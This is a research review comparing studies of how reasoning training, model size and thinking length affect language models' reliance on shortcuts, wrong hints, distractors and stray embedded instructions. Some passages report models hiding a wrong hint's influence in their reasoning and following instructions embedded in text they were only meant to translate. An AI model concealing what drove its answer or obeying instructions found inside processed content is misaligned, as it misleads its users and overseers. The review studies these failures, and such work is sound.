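The number of ideal structures can also stay the same when a model improves. Fu and colleagues conclude that distillation does not improve causal structure, and on the 32B base the number was three after both instruction tuning and distillation. But by their own measure, the average effect of a wrong suggestion was 5.3% after instruction tuning and 2.5% after distillation. The difference came mainly from addition, where a wrong suggestion reduced the instruction-tuned model's accuracy by 19.7%.

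QwQ-32B also differs from the other two models in its training questions and amount of training. The table is consistent with a benefit from RLVR, but it can't separate the effect of RLVR from the effects of other differences in how each developer trained its model.

### Following one model through training

To isolate the effect of the training method, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct themselves, using GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of maths problems. They tested the model at several points during training, on easier arithmetic than in their earlier tests. The table gives the relative effect of a wrong suggestion on each task.

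| Task | Before GRPO | 200 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 13.1% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Six-digit addition | 7.2% | 9.9% | 58.1% | 20.4% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 6.3% | 8.1% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 11.2% | 21.9% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 3.8% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 3.1% | 1.3% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Average | 7.5% | 7.7% | 12.8% | 5.5% |
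| Ideal structures | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The number of ideal structures rose steadily from one to four, while average task accuracy rose only from 59% to 62%. The model improved on ProofWriter even though it trained only on maths. By the end of training, wrong suggestions had little effect on any of the logic tasks or on Math500.

On both arithmetic tasks, however, the model became more vulnerable. The effect of a wrong suggestion on addition rose from 7.2% to 58.1% at 1,000 steps, then fell to 20.4%. The average effect across the six tasks also peaked at 1,000 steps, even though the number of ideal structures had risen to three. The upgrade on LogiQA depends on a fall from 3.1% to 1.9%, which happened to cross the significance threshold.

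Fu and colleagues also trained the base version of the model, which had received no instruction tuning. Averaged over the same six tasks, the effect of a wrong suggestion fell from 56% to 15% in the first 600 steps, then to 11%, before rising back to 15%. The number of ideal structures understates this improvement. It went from 0 to 1 at 600 steps, back to 0 at 1,000 and up to 2 at 2,000. Much of the improvement may not be specific to reasoning, though, because the average effect was already 7.5% in Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the model before GRPO.

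#### Adding irrelevant conditions

The researchers then tested the models on Math500-Noop, which contains a different kind of misleading material. To create it, GPT-4.1-mini added one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each Math500 problem. For example, one problem defines a function f(x) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). The altered version adds the conditions a = 7 and b = −5, which don't affect the answer.

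Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's relative gap between the two test sets fell from 39% to about 17% after 2,000 steps of GRPO. This is the most relevant result in the paper on reasoning training and distractors, because it compares the same model on matched questions before and after training. The drop is also much larger than the change in the average effect of a wrong suggestion.

It is not obvious why GRPO would have this effect. The researchers did not add irrelevant conditions to the training problems, so they did not deliberately train the model to ignore them. One plausible explanation is that training on difficult maths problems already discourages a model from combining numbers in the most obvious way, because doing so gives wrong answers. Another is that the model simply became better at maths, and robustness improved with competence, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found for other kinds of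 variation.

A control trained on the same problems with only their final answers would help separate these explanations, but Fu and colleagues did not include one. They also did not test a larger Qwen model on Math500-Noop, so the result shows that GRPO helps, but not that it helps more than scale does. Contamination adds further doubt, as does the possibility that even uninformative rewards would have helped.

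Fu and colleagues report what they call a marginally significant correlation of −0.68 (p = 0.065) between changes in the number of ideal structures and changes in the Math500-Noop gap. It is based on eight checkpoints from two training runs. Two of these are the starting points, where both changes are zero by definition, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that better causal structure and resistance to distractors develop together. It doesn't establish that one causes the other, since both could change during training for separate reasons.

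### Attempts to find the same effect elsewhere

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments exactly, but Jia and colleagues ran a close version of the suggestion test on a larger model of the same family, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of maths problems without hints, and added wrong hints when testing it. They trained one version with ordinary GRPO and another in which only the chain of thought contributed to parameter changes. Both versions followed wrong hints at similar rates throughout training, and the researchers concluded that neither method made the model robust to them.

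This result and the fall from 13.1% to 0% on Math500 could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Jia and colleagues let the model write new reasoning after reading the hint, while Fu and colleagues kept the old reasoning. RLVR may teach a model to take its answer from its written steps without preventing a hint from influencing those steps. The test in which the model writes new reasoning is closer to how people use it.

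In the same experiment, the model became less likely to mention a wrong hint in its reasoning when it followed one as ordinary GRPO training went on, which made the hint's influence harder to see. With the altered updates, it kept mentioning the hint in most such cases, though it followed hints just as often.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested the other part of the ideal structure, whether a model's answer follows from its reasoning. They inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's thinking and let the model continue. A model counted as faithful if the argument changed its reasoning or answer, and if the model kept a consistent position throughout or explained any change. They scored only cases in which the flawed argument contradicted the position the model had taken without it.

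| Training stage | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| RLVR only | 58.7% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLVR | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding RLVR after supervised fine-tuning lowered faithfulness by 13.8 points in Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and 10.5 points in Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that the reward depends on the answer and its format but not on whether the reasoning supports the answer. These drops are the opposite of what Fu and colleagues report for RLVR, and they come from two model families with several stages of training.

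The result still provides little evidence about shortcuts, because a model that silently corrects the flawed argument and gives the right answer counts as unfaithful here, even though it has resisted misleading material. Han and colleagues found that inconsistency after the flawed argument was the main source of failure, and that silent corrections were likely in maths and code, where a model has to fix a wrong step before it can finish.

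Model size had no consistent effect on this measure. Faithfulness rose from 42.0% for the 8B version of Qwen3 to 73.3% for the 32B version, partly because the smaller model often left its reasoning blank on one task. Faithfulness fell from 32.1% for gpt-oss-20b to 27.5% for gpt-oss-120b. Among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it rose slightly with size in the Qwen versions and fell slightly in the Llama versions.

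### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Distillation and RLVR both produce models that write long chains of thought. Distillation trains a model to reproduce a stronger model's text, including habits of phrasing that have nothing to do with the solution, whereas RLVR rewards those habits only when they accompany right answers.

Fu and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-3B on the same problems, OpenR1-Math-220k, once by distillation and once with GRPO. The distilled model scored higher on Math500, but the GRPO model scored higher on Math500-Noop. Because the ranking reverses, the result holds for both absolute and relative gaps, and a ceiling effect or a low baseline could not easily explain it.

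They also compared two released models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which is the same model trained further with GRPO. DeepScaleR did better on both test sets, and the gap between its two scores was smaller but still considerable. The researchers conclude that distillation introduces spurious correlations that later RLVR only partly removes.

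The reversal suggests only that distillation made this small model more accurate on ordinary problems but less able to cope with irrelevant conditions. Fu and colleagues did not identify what the model learned from the stronger model's text, for instance by finding a phrase or pattern in the training data and showing that the distilled model relied on it. They also did not repeat the comparison on a larger base model, where imitation might work better.

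Such comparisons depend on the details of training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) examines the common view that supervised fine-tuning memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes, and notes that earlier studies often trained briefly, used data of uneven quality or relied on small, early base models. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that, with suitable data, ordinary supervised fine-tuning can generalize as well as reinforcement learning or better. Both papers study overall generalization rather than reliance on particular cues, but they make it risky to treat one distillation run as typical of the method.

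The training data may matter as much as the method. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a test of models that use tools, found no close relationship between reasoning ability and robustness to noise. It attributes this to developers cleaning the data for reasoning training so thoroughly that models rarely encounter irrelevant or faulty material. When such material appears in a task, a strong reasoner may invent a justification for it. This fits the GRPO example above, since training can't reward a model for ignoring distractors if the questions contain none.

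Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, did put distractors in the training data. Their dataset paired questions with random documents, unrelated conversations or misleading passages written for the question. They trained the same starting models by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer. The scores below are harmonic means of 11 measures of performance with distractors present, including question answering, maths, social bias and tool use.

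| Starting model and distractor | No further training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random document | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, random conversation | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, misleading passage | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random document | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random conversation | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 |

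Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning in every row. Fine-tuning substantially lowered Qwen3-4B's scores, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting earlier skills. Such forgetting would lower scores even without distractors, so the table doesn't separate its effect from differences in how well the two methods teach models to resist irrelevant material. Measuring the reliance gap properly would require each trained model's score on the clean questions.

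The harmonic mean exaggerates some of the differences because it gives great weight to the lowest score. R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored only 1.7% on one tool-use test with a random document, and fine-tuning lowered this to 1.1%. That small drop lowered the harmonic mean, even though fine-tuning raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 17.4% to 37.8%. For this model and distractor, the two methods raised the ordinary average of the same 11 results by nearly the same amount, from 36.2% to 41.3% with fine-tuning and to 42.6% with reinforcement learning.

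Lee and colleagues also tried a reward that gives credit for identifying the useful information in the prompt as well as for the right answer. This raised Qwen3-4B's score from 31.5 to 33.4 with misleading passages, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score from 21.6 to 26.5 with random conversations. Unlike the basic GRPO reward, this reward can distinguish a right answer whose reasoning used the relevant material from one whose reasoning did not.

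## Studies that vary size and reasoning together

Fu and colleagues found that GRPO improved how a 3-billion-parameter model handled irrelevant conditions, but they did not test a larger model. A direct answer would require testing several sizes of one model family, each with and without reasoning training, both with and without the same cue. Each study below covers some of these combinations. Some studies switch on a thinking mode, some prompt the model to write out its steps, and some change how the model is trained.

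### Remarks that look like instructions

People often ask a model to translate, edit or summarize a text that contains notes meant for someone else. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark for this situation. Each item has one main instruction and a reference text with three stray remarks, drawn from more than 40 kinds. A model might be told to translate meeting notes that contain requests for JSON output, a fixed number of words or an explanation for a child. It should translate these requests without following them.

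Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the texts, a correct answer for each and five yes/no criteria. The criteria are whether the response carries out the main instruction, whether it ignores each of the three remarks (one criterion for each remark) and whether it keeps the right format. A response passes only if it meets all five. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the researchers checked the criteria and a sample of the judgments by hand. They placed the main instruction in the same message as the text, in a later message or in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), and averaged the results.

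With thinking switched off, larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 did worse. The 0.6-billion-parameter model passed 65.97% of the items, and the 235-billion-parameter model passed 37.6%. This drop looks steeper than it would on any single criterion because a model must meet every criterion to pass an item. If a model met each criterion equally often and independently of the others, a 65.97% pass rate would mean it met each one 92% of the time, and a 37.6% pass rate would mean 82%.

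The remarks are distractors, not learned correlations. Models probably obey them because instruction tuning taught them to act on requests, and they also apply this habit to requests that don't come from the user. DistractionIF therefore tests a failure related to shortcut use, but a model that does badly on it may still handle word overlap well.

Su and colleagues also did not report scores on the same texts without the remarks, so the reliance gap is unknown. Larger models are usually better at tasks such as translation, so they probably didn't fail because the main task was too hard. The small models' scores are harder to interpret, because a small model may ignore a remark when it doesn't recognize the remark as a request, much as the smallest model in Tang and colleagues' experiments seemed to miss the planted trigger.

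### Where thinking helped and where it hurt

Switching on thinking lowered scores in the dense Qwen3 models and raised them in the three mixture-of-experts models.

| Qwen3 models | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Effect of thinking on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense models | 0.6 to about 32 billion | All | Lower |
| 30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | Higher |
| 80B-A3B | 80 billion | 3 billion | Higher |
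| 235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | Higher |

Total size can't explain this pattern by itself. Thinking helped a 30-billion-parameter model and harmed a 32-billion one, so it doesn't simply start to help above a certain size. The number of parameters used per token can't explain the pattern either, because thinking helped two models that use 3 billion and harmed dense models that use several times as many.

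Architecture separates the models that gained from those that lost, but this is weak evidence that it was the cause. There are only three mixture models, and two of them are far larger than any of the dense ones. Su and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of scale, because dense models of the same size don't exist. Comparing the models with 30 and 32 billion parameters doesn't isolate architecture either, since Alibaba may have trained them differently. The 235-billion-parameter model also had more room to gain, because it passed so few items without thinking.

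A model such as Qwen3-235B-A22B has had reasoning training whether its thinking mode is on or off, so switching on thinking is also not the same as reasoning training.

Su and colleagues suggest that thinking draws a dense model's attention to the remarks, while a capable enough model can use the extra steps to separate them from the main instruction. Both explanations are plausible, but their scores don't test either one. One test would be to check whether models mention the remarks in their chains of thought and then decide to obey or ignore them.

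Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, found no such split with a different kind of distractor. He wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems and kept them private, which greatly reduces the risk that models had seen them in training. He tested 38 models on each problem with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The passage lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3 percentage points, and the loss did not differ detectably between models that reason by default and models with no reasoning mode.

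These models came from different developers, and Akimitsu's comparison of reasoning types doesn't hold size fixed. If the reasoning models were more accurate on the original problems, losing the same number of points would also give them a smaller relative gap.

Akimitsu also varied whether the prompt asked for a full explanation, which provides a comparison within the same models.

| Prompt | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with the passage | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
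|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for an explanation | 55.2% | 43.6% | 11.6 points | 21% |
| Request for an explanation | 62.2% | 49.1% | 13.1 points | 21% |

Asking for an explanation made the models more accurate but left the relative gap unchanged. However, when the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, 58% of responses contained one anyway, so the test doesn't cleanly compare reasoning with no reasoning. Ceiling effects are unlikely to matter, since even the best model missed about one in six of the original problems.

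### Does size make distracted answers more likely?

To find out why the larger Qwen3 models did worse, Su and colleagues measured the probability each dense model assigned to a correct answer and to a distracted one. They chose 131 items on which Qwen3-235B had failed badly, using its responses as the distracted answers and Gemini 3 Pro's as the correct ones.

Their measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, it is

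perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Su and colleagues divide the perplexity of the distracted answers by that of the correct answers. A ratio well above 1 means that the model assigns a much lower average probability per token to distracted answers than to correct ones.

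| Model | Correct answers | Distracted answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

The ratio falls as model size increases, except for a rise at 1.7 billion parameters. Su and colleagues conclude that scaling makes following the task less distinct from following the distraction.

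Some of this fall in the ratio, from 2.24 to 1.30, probably occurred because larger models predict most text better. Between the smallest and largest models, the log perplexity of the correct answers fell by about 37%. If the log perplexity of the distracted answers had fallen by the same proportion, the ratio would have dropped only to about 1.66. General improvement in prediction can therefore explain only part of the change.

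The distracted answers all came from the largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B, which could explain some of the rest. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family may assign them high probability because it writes in a similar style. Su and colleagues could have checked this by also measuring perplexity on Qwen3-235B's good answers to texts without remarks. The 32-billion-parameter model's own responses had a perplexity of only 1.80, so neither kind of answer closely resembled them.

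### Rewarding a model for ignoring the remarks

Reinforcement learning could counter the effect when the reward targeted it. Su and colleagues generated 2,000 new items and trained Qwen3-8B on them with GRPO. The reward was the share of the five criteria that a response met, and three of the five required ignoring the remarks.

| Test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and text in one message | 54.0% | 66.0% |
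| Instruction in a later message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |
| IFEval (ordinary instruction following) | 82.07% | 82.99% |

The gains were 12.0, 2.9 and 15.5 points, even though all the training items had the instruction and text in one message. The model did not get worse at following ordinary instructions, so it had not just learned to ignore requests.

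The perplexity ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, well below the 4-billion-parameter model's 1.81. Behaviour improved greatly while the ratio changed little, which suggests that the ratio does not closely track how often a model gets distracted.

This result is better evidence for targeted training than for reasoning training. The reward targeted failures caused by stray instructions, which a reward for correct maths answers does not. The training items also came from the same pipeline as the test items, so the model may have learned what Gemini's stray remarks look like, as models did with the templates in HANS. The researchers did not fine-tune the same model on the correct answers or apply GRPO to a larger model, so they can't tell whether reinforcement learning was necessary or whether the gain depends on size.

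### Llama models on word overlap

Unlike DistractionIF, the older Shortcut Suite can show how size and reasoning affect a learned correlation. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, and it includes pairs from HANS and altered pairs from MNLI. They tested Meta's Llama-2 chat models at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and later Llama-3 at 8 and 70 billion. None of these is a reasoning model in the current sense, and all are now several generations old. The results show how such models behaved when researchers prompted them to write out steps.

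Each cell in the table shows accuracy on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule works, followed by accuracy on those where it fails. Both figures are averages over the three versions of the rule.

| Prompt | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.1% / 37.3% | 98.2% / 16.3% | 68.8% / 43.1% | 83.9% / 59.2% | 92.6% / 49.3% |
| Direct answer, three examples | 58.6% / 56.0% | 92.4% / 24.3% | 99.8% / 2.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
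| Chain of thought | 65.8% / 40.7% | 55.4% / 57.7% | 72.0% / 46.6% | 58.6% / 80.1% | 73.9% / 76.3% |
| Chain of thought, three examples | 70.9% / 38.2% | 65.7% / 40.3% | 75.0% / 52.9% | Not tested | Not tested |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts when they answer directly. This is clearest with three examples in the prompt. Llama-2 70B then answered "entailment" almost every time, and its accuracy where the shortcut fails was 2.8%, compared with 56.0% for the 7B model. Without examples, the Llama-2 results don't consistently support the conclusion, because the 70B model did slightly better than the 7B model on these cases and the 13B model did much worse than both. Llama-3 did follow the pattern without examples, with accuracy falling from 59.2% for the 8B model to 49.3% for the 70B model.

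Chain of thought often changed the difference between the halves substantially. In Llama-2 13B, a difference of 82 points became one of about 2 points in the opposite direction. With three examples, the 70B model's difference fell from 97 points to 22. The 7B model's difference rose from about 3 points to 33.

A smaller imbalance doesn't necessarily mean the model understood the sentences better. Llama-2 13B answered "entailment" less often when it wrote out its reasoning, which raised its accuracy on one half of HANS and lowered it on the other. Its average accuracy across the two halves fell from 57.3% to 56.5%, where guessing would give 50%. It also favoured "entailment" on ordinary MNLI pairs, so part of its original imbalance was probably a general preference for that answer.

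Averaging the two halves shows how size and chain of thought worked together.

| Prompt, without examples | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 53.7% | 57.3% | 56.0% | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| Chain of thought | 53.3% | 56.5% | 59.3% | 69.4% | 75.1% |

Chain of thought raised average accuracy only in the 70B models. In Llama-3, neither a larger model nor chain of thought helped alone, but together they added about 3.6 points. Small models may make too many mistakes in their reasoning steps to benefit from writing them out. These differences are modest, and HANS has only thirty templates, so a few sentence patterns could account for much of the effect.

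#### Added phrases and changed style

The other three sets in Shortcut Suite alter MNLI pairs. One adds to the hypothesis a true but irrelevant phrase with a negation, such as "and green is not red". Another repeats a phrase such as "and red is red" five times, and the third rewrites the premise in the style of the Bible. The table gives the average gap in accuracy between ordinary pairs and these three sets.

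| Prompt, without examples | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3.2 points | −0.3 points | 4.7 points | 8.9 points | 12.0 points |
| Chain of thought | 2.4 points | 6.3 points | 6.1 points | 10.2 points | 19.3 points |

With chain of thought, the 70B model led its family on most sets in Shortcut Suite, but its gap was not smaller. Chain of thought widened the gap in four of the five models. In both families, the largest model had a wider gap than the smallest, with or without chain of thought. These results conflict with the researchers' general conclusion that chain of thought notably reduces reliance on shortcuts.

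The conflict is clearest in Llama-3 70B. With chain of thought, its accuracy rose from 74.5% to 79.0% on ordinary pairs but fell from an average of 62.5% to 59.7% on the altered pairs. The fall came entirely from the Bible-style set, where a separate model may have changed the meaning of some premises when rewriting them. Accuracy on the other two sets rose, but by less than on ordinary pairs, so their gap with ordinary pairs widened from 12.8 to 15.3 points. Altered meaning can't explain this wider gap, because adding a phrase that is always true does not change the right answer.

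One possible reason is that written steps let a model discuss the irrelevant phrase. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model described the premise as repetitions of "red is red" and overlooked the sentence that mattered. HANS has no extra text to discuss, so working through a sentence step by step is less likely to distract the model.

### Three training methods at three sizes

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) varied model size and training method. They trained Llama-3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, in which either 10% or 90% of the examples followed a spurious pattern. In one maths dataset, the correct answers in those examples were all between 1 and 5.

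The study compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual responses marked as good or bad. None of these is reasoning training. Some of the maths solutions contained worked steps, but these were available to all three methods. The experiment can therefore show whether the training method matters more than size, but not what reasoning adds.

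The largest changes occurred in a task where models answered questions from a document. In the spurious examples, the preferred response was always "no answer", so a model could learn to decline every question.

| Training method | 3B, from 10% to 90% spurious | 8B, from 10% to 90% spurious | 70B, from 10% to 90% spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2% → 12.2% | 48.2% → 13.3% | 47.2% → 7.0% |
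| DPO | 26.7% → 26.9% | 31.3% → 25.0% | 34.8% → 33.3% |
| KTO | 28.2% → 21.9% | 29.7% → 6.9% | 34.1% → 31.2% |

Model size had no consistent effect. The 70B model lost the most accuracy with supervised fine-tuning but the least with KTO, where the 8B model lost the most. For the 70B model, the accuracy losses with supervised fine-tuning and DPO differed by almost 39 points, more than the difference between any two sizes trained with the same method.

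However, Shuieh and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning for three passes through the data and DPO for one, and the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was almost seven times that for DPO. The DPO models may have avoided the spurious pattern mainly because training changed them less. Their accuracy also barely changed in most of the other tasks, whatever the share of spurious examples.

More spurious data did not always lower accuracy. On the maths set with answers from 1 to 5, the 70B model reached 62.2% accuracy after supervised fine-tuning with 10% spurious examples and 75.8% with 90%. It scored higher with DPO in both cases (86.6% and 85.4%). Shuieh and colleagues say that larger models may be more robust overall but call this result inconclusive. That seems right, given how much the direction of the effect varied between tasks.

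### How much extra size reasoning is worth

*When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) is the best-controlled study that varies both model size and reasoning training, but it measures ordinary accuracy and doesn't test for reliance on shortcuts. The researchers had Qwen3-235B answer the same questions with its thinking mode on and off, then used the answers to train base versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the answers produced with thinking on and another on those produced with it off.

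This design avoids several problems in other studies. The two models of each size have the same starting weights, training questions and teacher, and all the models come from one family. The reasoning models still train on far more text, because their training answers are longer. They also learn only by distillation, so the results don't directly apply to RLVR.

On open-ended questions and maths, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning matched or came close to the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary answers. Reasoning training helped less on general multiple-choice questions, where models with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters did about as well without it. Many tests of shortcuts, including HANS, ask the model to choose from fixed options, so reasoning training may not produce large gains on them.

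The comparison changes when it includes the compute used to answer. A 3-billion-parameter model that writes more than about 4.7 times as many tokens as a 14-billion-parameter one uses more compute. Boizard and colleagues looked for models whose accuracy no model using less compute could match. Models trained on ordinary answers met or nearly met this standard in most cases. Models trained on reasoning met it only on open-ended tasks and with at least 7 billion parameters. Below that size, failed attempts made their answers long and increased the compute they used.

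Accuracy and robustness tend to rise together, so a useful test would compare a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model with an equally accurate 14-billion-parameter model without reasoning training on the same distractors. If the distractors reduced the reasoning model's accuracy less, that would suggest a benefit beyond general competence. Other researchers could run this test using the code and paired training data that Boizard and colleagues released.

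They chose distillation partly because it usually works better than reinforcement learning alone in small models. They cite a DeepSeek result in which a distilled model averaged 71.55 across benchmarks and a counterpart trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.45. The order may be reversed for resistance to distractors, as Fu and colleagues found with their 3-billion-parameter model.

### The designs side by side

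The table lists what each comparison held fixed and the direction of each effect. It leaves out the three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, which differ in post-training but not in size.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Effect of a larger model | Effect of reasoning or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, thinking mode | Test items and model family | Worse without thinking | Worse in dense models, better in mixtures of experts |
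| Su and colleagues, GRPO | Starting model | Not tested | Better, with a reward aimed at the distractors |
| Akimitsu, irrelevant passage | Problems | Not tested | No detectable change in the absolute gap |
| Yuan and colleagues, word overlap | Test pairs, and weights when the prompt changes | Worse with direct answers and examples, mixed without examples | Better average accuracy only at 70B |
| Yuan and colleagues, added phrases and style | Same as above | Wider gap from smallest to largest | Wider gap in four of five models without examples |
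| Shuieh and colleagues, spurious training data | Datasets, but not learning rate or number of passes | No consistent direction | No reasoning training; the method often mattered more than size |
| Boizard and colleagues, ordinary accuracy | Base models, questions and teacher | Better | Better on open-ended and maths tasks; shortcuts not tested |

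## What longer thinking does with irrelevant information

Fu and colleagues found that sensitivity to irrelevant conditions dropped after GRPO training, which changes a model's weights. The length of a model's thinking can vary between answers with the same weights, so their result doesn't show whether the trained model would do better or worse if it thought for twice as long.

Longer thinking could make a model either less or more likely to rely on irrelevant information. Extra steps give it a chance to identify an irrelevant number and discard a calculation that used it, but also more chances to use the number or return to it after setting it aside. The effect may also depend on the model. In DistractionIF, turning on thinking helped some Qwen3 models and harmed others.

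### Irrelevant statements in school maths

The best-known early evidence comes from a test set called GSM-NoOp. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built it in *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers can change, then adding statements that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The right total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and Meta's Llama-3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

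Adding an irrelevant statement to problems lowered accuracy in every model Mirzadeh and colleagues tested. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini had the largest drop, at over 65%, and OpenAI's first large reasoning model, o1-preview, also declined significantly. When the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant statement, accuracy mostly stayed about as low as before, though a few weaker models improved a lot. Showing the models eight other problems whose solutions ignored an irrelevant statement made no difference to Llama-3 8B's score and slightly lowered Phi-3's.

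The researchers suggest that models subtract the small kiwis because similar statements in their training data usually called for subtraction. That would be a spurious correlation in the strict sense, but a model might instead interpret the statement as a sign that the small kiwis shouldn't count.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates some of the possible causes by rebuilding GSM-NoOp with misleading statements written by Claude Opus 4.7 and comparing them with harmless filler of the same length. Filler without digits had no detectable effect, so the extra length was not the problem. Filler containing the same numbers as the misleading statements lowered accuracy by 0.067 when models answered directly and by 0.052 when they wrote a chain of thought.

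The misleading statements lowered accuracy by roughly 0.10, both with direct answers and with a chain of thought. That is about 1.5 times the drop from this filler with direct answers, and about twice the drop with a chain of thought. An unneeded number therefore seems to account for at least half of the drop, and the meaning of the statement for the rest. A chain of thought helped slightly with the filler but hardly at all with the misleading statements.

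### Two ways to vary the length

Those experiments did not vary how long a reasoning model thinks. Researchers can vary this by setting a budget, either telling the model how many tokens to use or choosing a low, medium or high effort level. They can also have the model answer the same question several times, rank the answers by length and compare accuracy at each rank.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, used both budgets and ranking. To set budgets, they gave Anthropic's Claude models and several open models a token limit, such as 1,024 or 4,096, and a phrase such as "think harder". For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in effort levels. For ranking, they sampled five answers to each question without mentioning length.

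Ranking answers to the same question by length controls for the question's difficulty, but not for the trouble a model has on a particular attempt. Suppose a model solves a problem in 200 tokens on three of five attempts. On the other two, it starts with a mistake, spends 800 tokens trying to fix it, and succeeds once. All the short answers are right and only half the long ones are, even though the extra thinking corrected an answer that would otherwise have been wrong.

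Models seem to think longer when an attempt goes wrong. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li et al., 2026) reports that reasoning models form an early guess about the answer and tend to reflect excessively when their later reasoning conflicts with it.

A link between longer thinking and less bias can also be misleading. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies estimation questions in which a result on one side of a threshold is "bad" by the model's own values. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less bias on eight of the nine questions. However, most models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side. Because the first estimate influenced the length of reasoning, the paper warns against concluding that longer reasoning helps prevent bias.

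A budget avoids this problem because the experimenter sets it before the model starts. But Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the reasoning length they requested and the length they got. An instruction to be brief or thorough may also change how the model reasons. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) note that a shorter chain of thought may only show that the model stopped sooner, so they compare paired runs of the same question at matched reasoning lengths.

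### Counting two things

In the simplest test by Gema and colleagues, the prompt begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Between the statement and the question, the researchers inserted one to five distractors, which were either numerical statements, such as probabilities, or Python code that suggests another way of counting. They wrote 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

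| Distractors | How length varied | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Budget | Fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% | No comparable fall | Stable |
| Numerical | Ranking | Similar fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors | Fell slightly |
| Python code | Budget | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | No significant change | Rose, from a lower level |
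| Python code | Ranking | Smaller fall than with a budget | No significant change | Rose with one distractor, unclear with more |

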